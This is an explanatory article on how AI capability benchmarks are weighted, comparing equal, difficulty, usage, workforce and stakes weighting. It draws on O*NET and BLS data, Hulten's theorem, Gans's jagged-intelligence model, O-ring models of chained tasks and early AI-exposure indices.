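# Weighting AI capability evaluations by how often tasks occur in real deployments

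## What it means to weight an evaluation of AI

Developers, buyers and governments judge AI models largely by their scores on tests, and most tests combine many tasks. A model can do very well on some tasks and badly on others. For example, it may prove a theorem that would take a mathematician weeks but make mistakes in a spreadsheet that an office clerk could finish in a morning. An overall score combines both results into one number, and the meaning of that number depends on how much each task counts.

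Researchers call this unevenness "jagged" capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in longer work. Capability can be just as uneven within office work. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick scored between 28 and 30 on one database question over four runs, but between 1 and 4 on a question about CSV files, a plain-text spreadsheet format.

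### The weighted average

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, so that different models can take the same test. Evaluators often report one figure, the proportion of correct outputs across all the items, according to NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That figure is a case of a more general formula:

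$$S = \sum_i w_i \, s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, and $w_i$ is the task weight, the share of the overall score that the task contributes. A plain average over $m$ tasks sets every $w_i$ to $1/m$. This is equal weighting, and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes it as the default in well-known test suites such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU. Some leaderboards average logarithms of scores, or ranks, but these have the same form with a different $s_i$. (A median or a voting rule does not.)

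Weighting all tasks equally is a choice, and *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that it needs a reason like any other weighting, because benchmark tasks, unlike voters in an election, have no claim to equal treatment. Weighting each question equally can also weight kinds of task unequally. If a test has 800 algebra questions and 200 questions about email, algebra makes up 80 per cent of the score, perhaps only because algebra questions were easier to collect. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) found a subtler case in VTAB, a suite of image tasks, where two tasks use the same images and so count that source twice.

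METR, a research group, estimates how long a task (in human working time) an AI model can complete. It groups similar tasks into families, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares three ways of weighting the tasks in the statistics behind those estimates. If one family has 100 tasks and another has one, counting every task equally gives the large family 100 times the weight of the small one. Counting every family equally gives them equal weight. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, which gives the large family ten times the weight of the small one. None of the three is an error, because each averages over a different imagined population of tasks.

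Whether the choice matters for a comparison of two models, A and B, depends on the differences between them:

$$S_A - S_B = \sum_i w_i \,(s_i^A - s_i^B)$$

Weights can change which of two models ranks higher only if each model is better at some task. Suppose model A scores 0.90 on theorems and 0.40 on spreadsheets, while model B scores 0.60 and 0.66. With equal weights, A leads by 0.65 to 0.63. If spreadsheets make up nine tenths of the score, B leads by 0.65 to 0.45. A task's nominal weight can also overstate its effect on the comparison, because a task on which every model scores about 0.98 adds almost nothing to the difference between models, however large its $w_i$.

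Weights also affect what developers work on. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* identifies the easiest way to reach the top of a leaderboard that uses a plain average. The developer trains on the datasets where special training would raise the score most, until the gap to the top closes. If the weights were unequal, the developer would multiply each possible gain by the dataset's weight and choose the datasets with the largest results.

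### The candidate weights

Five ways of setting the weights recur in the debate, and each answers a different question.

- *Equal weighting* counts every test item or task class the same. It answers the question of how well a model does on this particular collection of tasks, and it inherits whatever the builders of the test happened to collect.
- *Weighting by difficulty for humans* counts a task more if fewer skilled people can do it. Its usual form is the hard-problem test, a benchmark of olympiad or research mathematics, for example, which in effect gives easier work a weight of zero. The question is how far the upper limit of AI ability has moved.
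- *Usage weighting* counts tasks in proportion to how often people bring them to an AI system. It answers the question of how well a model serves the requests it gets.
- *Workforce weighting* counts tasks in proportion to the working time, employment or pay they account for, whether or not anyone uses AI for them. The question is how much of the economy's work a model could do.
- *Stakes weighting* counts tasks in proportion to the harm or benefit that success or failure would cause. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes the version common in safety engineering, in which risk is severity multiplied by likelihood.

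One benchmark can report several of these at once. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of AI agents on office software, reports unweighted, time-weighted and price-weighted scores. The time-weighted score multiplies the score on each task by the hours of human labour the task takes, then adds up the results. The price-weighted score does the same with an estimate of what the task would cost to buy. The time-weighted score is therefore measured in hours, and half-completing a ten-hour task adds as much to it as completing five one-hour tasks. This may overstate an agent's usefulness if half a financial model is worth nothing to the client.

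An evaluator can also leave the weights open. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) treats a benchmark result as a profile of separate scores, to which each user applies their own weights. This suits a bank choosing a model for its own back office, but it does not help a government that wants to know how AI will affect a whole country, because the government still has to choose the weights.

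### O\*NET and the employment figures joined to it

Workforce weighting needs a list of the tasks that people do at work. Most research takes it from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US government database that describes occupations by their tasks and activities. The U.S. Department of Labor gathers much of the data by surveying workers at randomly sampled businesses, and covers about 200 occupations a year. O\*NET has data from workers or occupational experts for 912 occupations, according to its *What's New?* (2026), so covering them all at that pace takes more than four years.

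The basic unit is the task statement, a sentence describing one duty. O\*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 of them, each belonging to exactly one occupation, so similar work appears many times in different words. O\*NET connects similar tasks through 2,087 "detailed work activities" that cut across occupations, such as "Advise others on health and safety issues". Each detailed activity falls under one intermediate activity, which falls under one general activity. O\*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* records 24,087 links between tasks and detailed activities, about twelve per activity.

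O\*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* defines three scales on which workers rate the tasks of their own occupation. Importance runs from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). Relevance is the percentage of workers who say the task is part of their job. Frequency has seven steps, from once a year or less to hourly or more. A task is "core" if at least 67 per cent of workers find it relevant and its average importance is at least 3.0, and "supplemental" otherwise.

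These scales omit task difficulty and duration, both of which an evaluator would want. O\*NET rates the level at which an occupation needs a skill (speaking gets 70 out of 100 for lawyers and 54 for paralegals), but it has no such rating for tasks. An hourly task may take one minute and a monthly task two days, but the frequency scale records only how often each is done.

The number of people doing the work comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Its survey of employers, described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, estimates employment and pay for about 830 occupations from a sample of some 1.1 million establishments. Both agencies use the same classification of occupations: lawyers are 23-1011 in the government's standard list and 23-1011.00 in O\*NET. A researcher can match the codes and compute a weight for task $t$ in occupation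 $o$:

$$w_t \propto E_o \, a_t$$

where $E_o$ is the number of workers in the occupation and $a_t$ is the share of their time that the task takes. Multiplying by average pay gives a weight by wages instead. The employment figure comes from the BLS, but $a_t$ comes from nowhere, since O\*NET does not record hours. Researchers have to assume it, for instance by splitting an occupation's time equally among its tasks or in proportion to their importance or frequency. O\*NET also divides some occupations more finely than the BLS does, which forces a further guess about how many workers belong in each part.

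The joined data leave out much of what people do. The BLS survey excludes the self-employed, household workers, unpaid family workers, the armed forces and most of farming. O\*NET describes occupations, so it omits homework, trip planning and personal health questions, though people take all of these to chatbots. Both sources describe the United States, and a country with more farmers or fewer lawyers would need different weights. The data are also slow to reflect new tasks. O\*NET's August 2026 release updated its lists of emerging tasks for only 49 occupations, and the BLS estimates for May 2025 pool survey answers going back to November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

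### Automation, augmentation and the two outcomes to predict

A weight based on employment or use does not show what happens to the person who did the task before. In automation, the AI does the task itself, as when an accountant hands over a bank reconciliation and files the result. In augmentation, the AI helps a person do the task, as when the accountant asks why two totals disagree and then fixes the ledger. A count of requests records one use in each case. The distinction also depends on how much work is counted as one unit. Epoch AI, a research group that builds and studies benchmarks, reports in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. An AI that fully automates one step may be augmenting the job as a whole.

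*Position* (Lee, 2026) separates capability, which tasks AI can do at a given quality and cost, from realized use, which tasks it does in practice. Costs, company rules, managers' beliefs and workers' willingness to use AI all affect whether capability turns into use. Benchmarks measure only capability, however they are weighted. Better weights can make a score better reflect the work that matters, but they cannot predict how fast firms will adopt a model.

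People hope to predict two outcomes from such scores. Economic disruption covers changes in employment, pay, hours and the way firms organise work. Risk of harm covers damage from accidents and misuse, from bad medical advice to an attack on a power grid. The same weights may not suit both, as an invented example shows. Suppose people ask an AI to do an ordinary task a billion times a year, and one attempt in a hundred causes a $1 loss, for an expected loss of $10 million. Suppose ten people a year also ask for help with an attack, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing $10 billion in damage, for an expected loss of $1 billion. Usage weighting would give the attack almost no weight, while stakes weighting would give it a hundred times the weight of the ordinary task. But if each ordinary error cost $500, the ordinary task would have an expected loss of $5 billion and outweigh the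 attack. Stakes weighting therefore favours rare tasks only when their expected losses are larger. Judging that requires estimates of severity and likelihood, which are very uncertain for rare events.

### The case for hard problems and the case for common tasks

Supporters of hard-problem tests want evaluations to tell models apart, and a test can't do that for the leading models once they all pass it. Some evaluators choose weights on this basis. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, automatically gives more weight to benchmarks that separate current models and less to saturated ones.

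Hard problems in mathematics and science are also easy to grade, because an answer or a formal proof is right or wrong and a program can often check it. Tests that resemble real work tend to be harder to grade. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) notes that they score long tasks involving tools or rely on judges' preferences between two outputs, and a preferred report can still contain a wrong figure.

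The argument most relevant to prediction is that hard tests show what may come next. A survey of present use cannot reveal an ability that no model had last year. Epoch AI gives the example of cybersecurity, where benchmark results were arguably a warning sign before an incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Epoch AI also maintains a set of open mathematical problems, each chosen because solving it would have a reasonable chance of requiring a new idea.

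The opposing case is that common tasks are what people use AI for and what employers pay for. A small gain on a task that millions of people do every day can be worth more than a large gain on one that a few hundred specialists do. Good results on other tasks also may not carry over to common ones. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* compared its own rankings on routine office tasks with those of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which pools many standard benchmarks, and found the index an unreliable guide to "common, mundane enterprise tasks". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what they do reliably in real settings.

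Weighting by difficulty and weighting by usage both have problems. Tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for a model. When NIST analysed the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question-writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. All the questions were meant to be hard, so the labels covered a narrow range, but the result is still evidence against using human difficulty as a general scale of AI progress. Common tasks saturate sooner, and usage weights depend partly on capability, because people stop bringing an AI the tasks it fails at and those tasks drop out of the average. Workforce weighting avoids this problem, but it counts work that people may never hand to an AI.

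The dispute matters less in practice if models that are better at one kind of task tend to be better at others. Epoch AI finds that benchmark scores correlate strongly even across different subjects, which allows it to combine them into a single index. If that held for ordinary work as well, most weightings would rank models in nearly the same order. Weightings could still produce different absolute scores, which matter more than rankings for forecasting effects on jobs or harm. For example, a model might outperform its rivals at both theorems and spreadsheets but still be too unreliable at spreadsheets for anyone to delegate that work to it.

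## What economic theory says the weights should be

Suppose a firm is choosing between two AI models for three kinds of task: drafting emails, reconciling spreadsheets and proving olympiad theorems. Model A succeeds on 98 per cent of the emails, 70 per cent of the spreadsheets and 90 per cent of the proofs. Model B succeeds on 95, 90 and 40 per cent. These success rates and the weights in the table are invented.

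| Weighting | Emails | Spreadsheets | Proofs | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Usage | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Stakes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Usage weighting puts B ahead, even though A is better at the emails that make up 70 per cent of use. A's advantage on emails is only three percentage points, so they add 0.021 to its score relative to B's. Proofs add another 0.005, and spreadsheets subtract 0.058. The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the share of proofs. If proofs rose from 1 to 6 per cent of use at the expense of spreadsheets, A would be ahead again.

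The stakes weights favour A because they treat a failed proof as very costly, which it might be if the proofs certified aircraft software. If the costly errors were in payroll spreadsheets, the weights on spreadsheets and proofs might be the other way round, and B would lead by 0.805 to 0.768. Stakes weighting therefore has no built-in preference for difficult problems. (For rare disasters the weights depend on a formula for expected severe harm, which belongs with the tests for dangerous capabilities.)

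### When a benchmark is too optimistic

A buyer usually wants to know how often an AI will fail in use, and has only its failure rate on a test. Let $e_i$ be the AI's error rate on task class $i$, $b_i$ the weight of that class in the benchmark and $d_i$ its weight in deployment, meaning in the buyer's own use. The difference between the two overall error rates is

$$\sum_i d_i e_i - \sum_i b_i e_i = \sum_i (d_i - b_i)\, e_i$$

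Each set of weights adds up to 1, so the differences $d_i - b_i$ add up to zero. Subtracting the average error $\bar e$ from every $e_i$ therefore leaves the total unchanged:

$$\sum_i (d_i - b_i)\, e_i = \sum_i (d_i - b_i)(e_i - \bar e)$$

The gap is positive, meaning the benchmark is too optimistic, when the AI tends to have above-average error rates on the classes that count for more in use than in the benchmark. It is negative when those error rates tend to be below average. If the AI has the same error rate on every class, the weights make no difference.

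In the invented example, switching from equal weighting to usage weighting lowers A's error rate from 0.14 to 0.10 and B's from 0.25 to 0.07. The equally weighted benchmark therefore overstates both models' error rates in use, and B's by much more, which is why the ranking changes. Under the stakes weights, B's weighted error is 0.445, so the same benchmark greatly understates B's error for a buyer with those stakes.

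The sign of the gap therefore has to be measured, and evaluators rarely try to measure it. A LessWrong post, *the benchmark trap*, points out that no standard requires them to disclose how far a benchmark's weights differ from those that matter in operation. Medicine has examples in both directions. According to *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, many clinical AI systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark results have helped patients. The weights may not be the cause, since a clinical tool can also fail because it fits badly into the working day. The formula leaves out such causes. It assumes the AI does as well on real spreadsheets as on test ones, which may be false if the real ones have merged cells and missing months.

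### Gans's model of uneven reliability

The economist Joshua Gans has proposed a reason to expect benchmarks to be generally too optimistic. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. "Knowledge points", tasks for which the AI has the correct answer, are scattered along the line. The AI estimates the answer to a task between two knowledge points from the answers at those points.

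How well this works depends on how quickly the correct answers change along the line. Gans assumes that they follow Brownian motion, a continuous random walk in which the expected squared difference between two answers equals the distance between the two tasks. For a task at distance $d$ from one end of a gap of length $X$, the AI's expected squared error is then

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{d\,(X-d)}{X}$$

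The error is zero at a knowledge point and largest in the middle of a gap. Averaged over a gap of length $X$, it is $X/6$, so longer gaps have larger average errors. Users may have seen an overall score, but they do not know where the gaps are, so they cannot tell whether a given task is close to a knowledge point.

Gans then uses a bridge, whose pylons stand for knowledge points, to explain how long a gap the typical task falls into. Half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. A person walking across covers 20 per cent of the distance on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ metres. This is the inspection paradox, in which a point chosen at random is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one. If the walker's limit is an average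 of 6 metres, an engineer relying on the 5-metre figure would wrongly conclude that the bridge is safe.

The size of the effect depends on how uneven the gaps are. Let CV be their coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The average gap a user experiences is the plain average multiplied by $1 + \text{CV}^2$. The bridge's spans have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so CV is 0.6 and the formula gives $5 \times 1.36 = 6.8$.

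Gans compares this experience with a benchmark that counts every gap equally, much as a test suite does when it averages one score per subject. He defines reliability $R$ as the average squared error that a user can tolerate divided by the average squared error that occurs. It follows that

$$R_{\text{experienced}} = \frac{R_{\text{benchmark}}}{1 + \text{CV}^2}$$

If the knowledge points are scattered completely at random, CV is 1 and experienced reliability is half of what the benchmark implies. $R$ is a ratio of errors, so this does not mean that an AI with 90 per cent accuracy on a test is right 45 per cent of the time in use.

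Relying on the AI for every task is worthwhile when $R$ is at least 1. A manager who goes by the benchmark will adopt the AI once $R_{\text{benchmark}}$ reaches 1, but workers benefit only once it reaches $1 + \text{CV}^2$. Gans calls the range between those values the over-adoption interval, where the firm adopts a tool that makes its workers' results worse on average. The interval runs from 1 to 1.36 for gaps like the bridge's spans, and from 1 to 2 for randomly scattered knowledge points. Training that only makes knowledge denser everywhere does not remove the problem. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer ones still make up 80 per cent of the walk.

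The unevenness matters more when stakes are high. Gans considers users for whom losses also rise with the square of $\sigma^2$, so that one large error is much worse than several small ones. When knowledge points are scattered randomly, that squared term averages three times as much in use as on the benchmark. A single ranking cannot serve all users, because those with high stakes may reasonably choose an AI with a worse average but fewer long gaps, while those with little to lose choose the one with the better average.

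A plain average can also lead a developer to choose the wrong repair. With one 2-metre span and one 8-metre span, adding a pylon in the middle of the long span cuts the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while adding it in the middle of the short span cuts that average only to 6.6. The engineer's average falls to 3.3 metres either way, so a developer judged by that figure gains nothing by choosing the more useful repair.

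### Do tasks arrive without regard to where the AI is good?

These results depend on tasks arriving evenly along the line. If people brought four fifths of their tasks to the short spans, their average would be 3.2 metres, and the engineer's figure of 5 metres would be too pessimistic. In the bridge example, the benchmark is too optimistic only if more than half of the tasks fall on long spans.

There are good reasons to doubt that tasks arrive evenly. Developers train on what people write, and people write a lot about common problems. Gans lists data from product use as one way developers can find and fix clusters of failures, which directs their effort to the tasks customers bring. Users also stop making requests that go badly. But some tasks, such as filling in internal forms or using an old accounting package, are common inside one organisation and rare in public text. Gans counts specialised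 business formats and minority languages among the areas that training data may cover thinly. The benchmark could therefore be too pessimistic for a student who wants help with an essay and too optimistic for an insurer with its own claims software.

CV is also hard to measure, because distances between tasks have no agreed unit. Gans suggests using the spread of error rates across a benchmark's subjects as a warning sign, but says that estimating the gap from it would require further assumptions.

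A revised version for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), states that losses in deployment exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses most are the ones the system handles worst. This matches the weight-gap formula if "most" means "more than in the benchmark". The claim is safer than the fixed penalty of $1 + \text{CV}^2$, but each organisation has to check whether the condition holds for its own tasks.

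Gans therefore advises AI providers to publish performance by task category, so that organisations can apply their own weights. The January version gives a fuller list of what to report: the usual average, a measure of spread or of the worst categories, reweighted scores for a few typical settings such as consumer chat and office work, and a separate score for rare, serious failures. This would take evaluators little extra work, because they already have the item-level results. Buyers have the harder job of finding out which tasks their staff do and how often. The categories must also be narrow enough, because a single score for "spreadsheets" could hide the difference between a short span and a long one.

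### Weights as incentives

A published score is a target as well as a measurement, so the weights that best describe an AI's present usefulness may not be the best ones to publish. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat the problem as a game between a benchmark designer and an AI lab. The designer announces the weights. The lab then decides how much to spend on improving each skill, knowing that training runs are unpredictable and that the money may be wasted. For a single task, the best weight is

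$$v^* = w \cdot \frac{x}{x + r s}$$

where $w$ is the task's value to society, $x$ is how readily effort improves performance, $s$ is the random variation in the result and $r$ is the lab's aversion to risk. Take two tasks with the same value, $w = 1$. If the first has $x = 4$ and $rs = 1$, its weight is 0.8. If the second has $x = 1$ and $rs = 4$, its weight is 0.2. The designer puts less weight on a valuable task if labs can hardly improve it or if its score moves mostly by chance. With many tasks the formula uses matrices, because training for one task can improve others.

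How often a task occurs enters this formula only through $w$, so someone still has to decide what society values. Haupt and colleagues tried out the theory by taking $w$ from a survey of 1,500 workers, who had said which of their tasks they wanted AI to automate and where they wanted people to stay involved. They matched these wishes to the questions in OLMES, a collection of standard tests for language models. None of the questions from its three mathematics sets was on the "Pareto frontier" for worker welfare, meaning that for each one, some other question served the workers' wishes better on one count and no worse on the other.

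This is evidence against weighting mathematics heavily if the aim is to help people with their present jobs, but it has little bearing on the value of mathematics for research. Haupt and colleagues note that workers' preferences leave out consumers, safety and long-run innovation, and long-run innovation is the main reason anyone would give for wanting an AI that proves theorems.

### Hulten's theorem and weights by cost

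For a government that wants to forecast the effect of AI on the whole economy, the standard starting point is a result by the economist Charles Hulten. If a firm spends 5 per cent of its costs on bookkeeping and AI makes bookkeeping 20 per cent cheaper, the firm's total costs fall by 1 per cent. Hulten's theorem extends this arithmetic to a national economy:

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx \sum_i c_i \, g_i$$

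TFP is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The weight $c_i$ is task $i$'s share of total costs, and $g_i$ is the proportion of that cost AI saves. The theorem assumes that firms already use their resources efficiently and that the change is small. Under those conditions, moving people and money between tasks afterwards adds very little to the gain, so the original cost shares are enough to estimate it.

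This is the clearest theoretical case for workforce weighting, specifically for weighting tasks by pay (plus the cost of equipment where it matters). Neither a task's difficulty for humans nor the number of requests for it affects its weight separately. A task that few people can do counts for more only if employers spend more on it in total, and a million requests for birthday poems may represent almost no cost.

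Acemoglu (2025) used the theorem in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* to estimate how much AI would raise TFP over ten years. He took the tasks that AI would affect to be 4.6 per cent of the economy and the average cost saving on them to be 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a rise of about 0.66 per cent. Acemoglu thought this was too high, because the evidence on cost savings came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowered the estimate to less than 0.53 per cent.

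Acemoglu calls a task easy to learn if it has an objective measure of success from which an AI can learn. A task is hard to learn if the right decision depends on many details of the context and nobody can say precisely what a good outcome is. By this definition, an olympiad proof is easy because a program can check it, while deciding how to handle a long-standing customer's complaint is hard. A test of problems that people find hard can therefore consist entirely of tasks that are easy by this definition. If Acemoglu is right about which tasks hold AI back, the benchmarks that are hardest for people may be a poor guide to the work that AI will take longest to learn.

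The estimate is dated because the cost savings it uses came from experiments with early chatbots. The formula is less dated, since it can take newer inputs. The result is proportional to each input, so tripling both the affected share and the cost saving would raise it ninefold, to about 6 per cent.

A more basic objection is that cost shares understate the value of research. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *contra acemoglu on ai* argues that Acemoglu set aside the most important ways AI could affect growth, such as more fields coming to make discoveries with large amounts of computing, which could double the rate of productivity growth. An invention can benefit every firm that copies it, but the inventor's employer pays for only a small part of that benefit in wages. The social value of research then exceeds its cost share, contrary to the theorem's assumption of efficiency. This is the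 best economic argument for giving hard problems more weight than their share of the payroll. It applies to problems whose solutions others can build on, including some research mathematics but not olympiad questions, whose answers are already known.

Cost shares also change as AI spreads. Suppose that a product requires two tasks in fixed proportions and that each accounts for half of its cost. At first, a 10 per cent saving on either task lowers the total cost by 5 per cent. If AI then makes the first task 90 per cent cheaper, that task accounts for only 9 per cent of the remaining cost. Another 10 per cent saving on it lowers the total by 0.9 per cent, while the same saving on the second task would lower it by 9 per cent. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect economic growth, produces the same effect across a whole economy. Tasks that AI cannot yet do become bottlenecks,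 and they hold back output more when other tasks are poor substitutes for them. Weights from before AI arrived will therefore overstate the value of further progress on tasks that AI already does cheaply.

Even accurate cost shares can mislead about labour if an evaluator applies them to the wrong unit. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a study of automated reviews in corporate governance, warns that a success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases cost more than average. In an office with 900 routine reviews that take 10 minutes each and 100 exceptions that take 90 minutes each, an AI that handled every routine review would deal with 90 per cent of the cases but save only half of the labour. Payroll figures can also mislead. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, shows that hourly contracts cannot stop workers from spending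 extra time on tasks they enjoy, so two jobs with the same share of the payroll can differ in hours and in their mix of tasks.

### When one weak step spoils the rest

A weighted average treats success at one task as compensation for failure at another. Many jobs do not work like that. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe. Economists describe such work with the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model the qualities of the steps multiply:

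$$Q = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

If a job consists of reconciling a spreadsheet and then emailing the result, and the two steps fail independently, the invented model A completes the whole job 69 per cent of the time ($0.98 \times 0.70$) and model B 86 per cent ($0.95 \times 0.90$). Improving the weaker step has the larger effect, since one more percentage point on spreadsheets adds 0.98 points to A's success rate on the job, while one more point on emails adds only 0.70. These effects change as the AI improves, so no fixed set of weights can reproduce them.

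*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with limited time. When a machine takes over one step, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. For example, a worker might divide their time equally among four steps, with the quality of each proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one step at the worker's old quality, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three, and the quality of the product rises by a factor of $(4/3)^3$, or about 2.4. The firm would gain even if the machine did its step only half as well as the worker had. A benchmark that tests whether AI matches a human on each task would miss this gain.

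Pay can also rise, because automation makes the worker's remaining tasks more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of AI exposure, which add up the risk to each task in a job, overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. They also find that firms may automate several tasks at once after a long period of little automation, even if the machines improve smoothly.

The order of the steps matters too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that can give a run of consecutive steps to an AI and have a person check only the final output. They call such a run a chain. If $q_i$ is the AI's chance of success on step $i$ and $t$ is the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check the final result, the expected human time is

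$$\frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n}$$

because the person repeats the attempt until the whole chain succeeds. Their main example has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Checking time per AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

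If the firm picks the cheaper method for each step separately, it does the first two by hand and the third with AI, at a total cost of 35.4. If the AI does all three and a person checks only the final result, the cost is $4 / (0.95 \times 0.30 \times 0.90)$, or 15.6. The firm therefore gives the AI the second step, even though the AI fails at it 70 per cent of the time, because this avoids the expensive check on the first step. An evaluator who tested the AI on the second step alone would expect the firm to do that step by hand.

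In another example, Demirer and colleagues arrange the same four steps in two ways. Two of the steps suit AI fairly well and two do not. When suitable and unsuitable steps alternate, the cheapest plan uses no AI and costs 28. When the two suitable steps are adjacent, the AI does both as a chain and the cost falls to 24.2. An exposure measure that counted suitable steps would treat the two workflows as identical, since half of the steps suit AI in each.

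The evidence so far is consistent with the theory. Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of which O\*NET tasks AI could do with Anthropic's data on what people use its models for. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they took some sequences from a business association's descriptions of standard processes and generated others with a language model. Steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than expected by chance. Similar steps in different workflows were more likely to involve AI when the neighbouring steps did. AI did fewer steps in workflows where the AI-suitable steps were scattered than in workflows where the same number were close together. Some of this clustering may occur because neighbouring steps resemble each other in ways the ratings don't capture. The theory assumes that checking a long chain of AI steps takes no more time than checking the last one,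 which is more plausible for a program with automatic tests than for a legal brief.

Both theories are reasons not to score isolated tasks and average the results, whether the tasks are common or difficult. An evaluator can avoid much of the problem by testing whole workflows. The result then reflects any weak steps and the order of the steps. Cost shares can serve as weights between workflows, because a failure in one is less likely to ruin another.

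### How capability shapes usage weights

Because people stop bringing an AI the tasks it fails at, usage weights reflect what it could do in the past. (Surveys of workers allow a test of one version of this idea, an index that predicts adoption from AI's comparative advantage.) If $n_i$ is how often people need task $i$ done and $a_i$ is the share of those occasions on which they turn to the AI, the usage weight is

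$$u_i = \frac{n_i a_i}{\sum_j n_j a_j}$$

and $a_i$ rises with people's past success at the task.

Suppose people need two tasks done 100 times each. The AI succeeds at the first 95 per cent of the time and at the second 30 per cent of the time, so people bring it 90 of the first and 10 of the second. The usage-weighted score is 0.885. A new model then raises success on the second task to 80 per cent. With the old weights, the score rises by 0.05, although the AI now usually succeeds at a task that makes up half of people's needs. Later, people discover the improvement and bring it 90 of the second task as well. With weights updated to match, the score falls to 0.875, slightly below where it started, while the number of tasks the AI completes successfully has risen from 88.5 to 157.5.

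A usage-weighted score can therefore miss a large improvement when it happens and then record a decline when people start to benefit. Gans describes a related "abstention trap", in which users try only the tasks they believe to be safe, so they never find out that a new model can do others. A test of hard problems avoids this trap. A test of ordinary tasks that people do not yet use AI for would also avoid it, and an evaluator could draw those tasks from workforce data.

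The dependence can also reinforce itself. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which data make already-automated tasks more productive and extend automation to new ones. They find that such an economy, left to itself, generally does not collect the best mix of data. If developers learn mainly from their users' requests, early strengths attract use, and the data from that use strengthen the same areas. Weighting by usage would then count progress most in the areas where it was already easiest.

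Gans's remedy is to report both the value users get from the AI and its coverage, meaning the share of their tasks they give to it. In the invented case, coverage rises from 50 to 90 per cent as people discover the new ability, so the fall in the average score no longer looks like a sign that the AI got worse.

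## Ratings of which tasks AI could do

Usage weights leave out work that people have not yet brought to an AI. Researchers can include it by asking whether AI could do each task in O\*NET, or at least speed it up. Testing every task realistically would be very expensive, so they have mostly relied on judgement. A person or a language model rates each task from its description, and the researchers average the ratings into a score for each occupation, called its theoretical exposure. This score has the same form as a weighted benchmark score, but each $s_i$ is an opinion about what an AI could do, not a test result.

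### Indices from before ChatGPT

In 2018 Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock published ratings of how well different kinds of work suit machine learning. Crowd workers judged O\*NET's detailed work activities against a rubric, which asked, for example, whether an activity has clearly defined inputs and outputs. The researchers averaged the answers into task scores, then averaged those into occupation scores, weighting each task by its O\*NET importance rating. They did not separately account for how often or for how long a worker does each task.

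In a 2019 paper, Michael Webb used patents instead of raters. Webb took verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. A task scores highly if its pairs are common in the patents. Webb weighted each task by the average of O\*NET's ratings of its frequency, importance and relevance, so tasks done hourly count for more than tasks done yearly. But the number of patents on a task measures how much inventors have worked on it, and their inventions may work badly.

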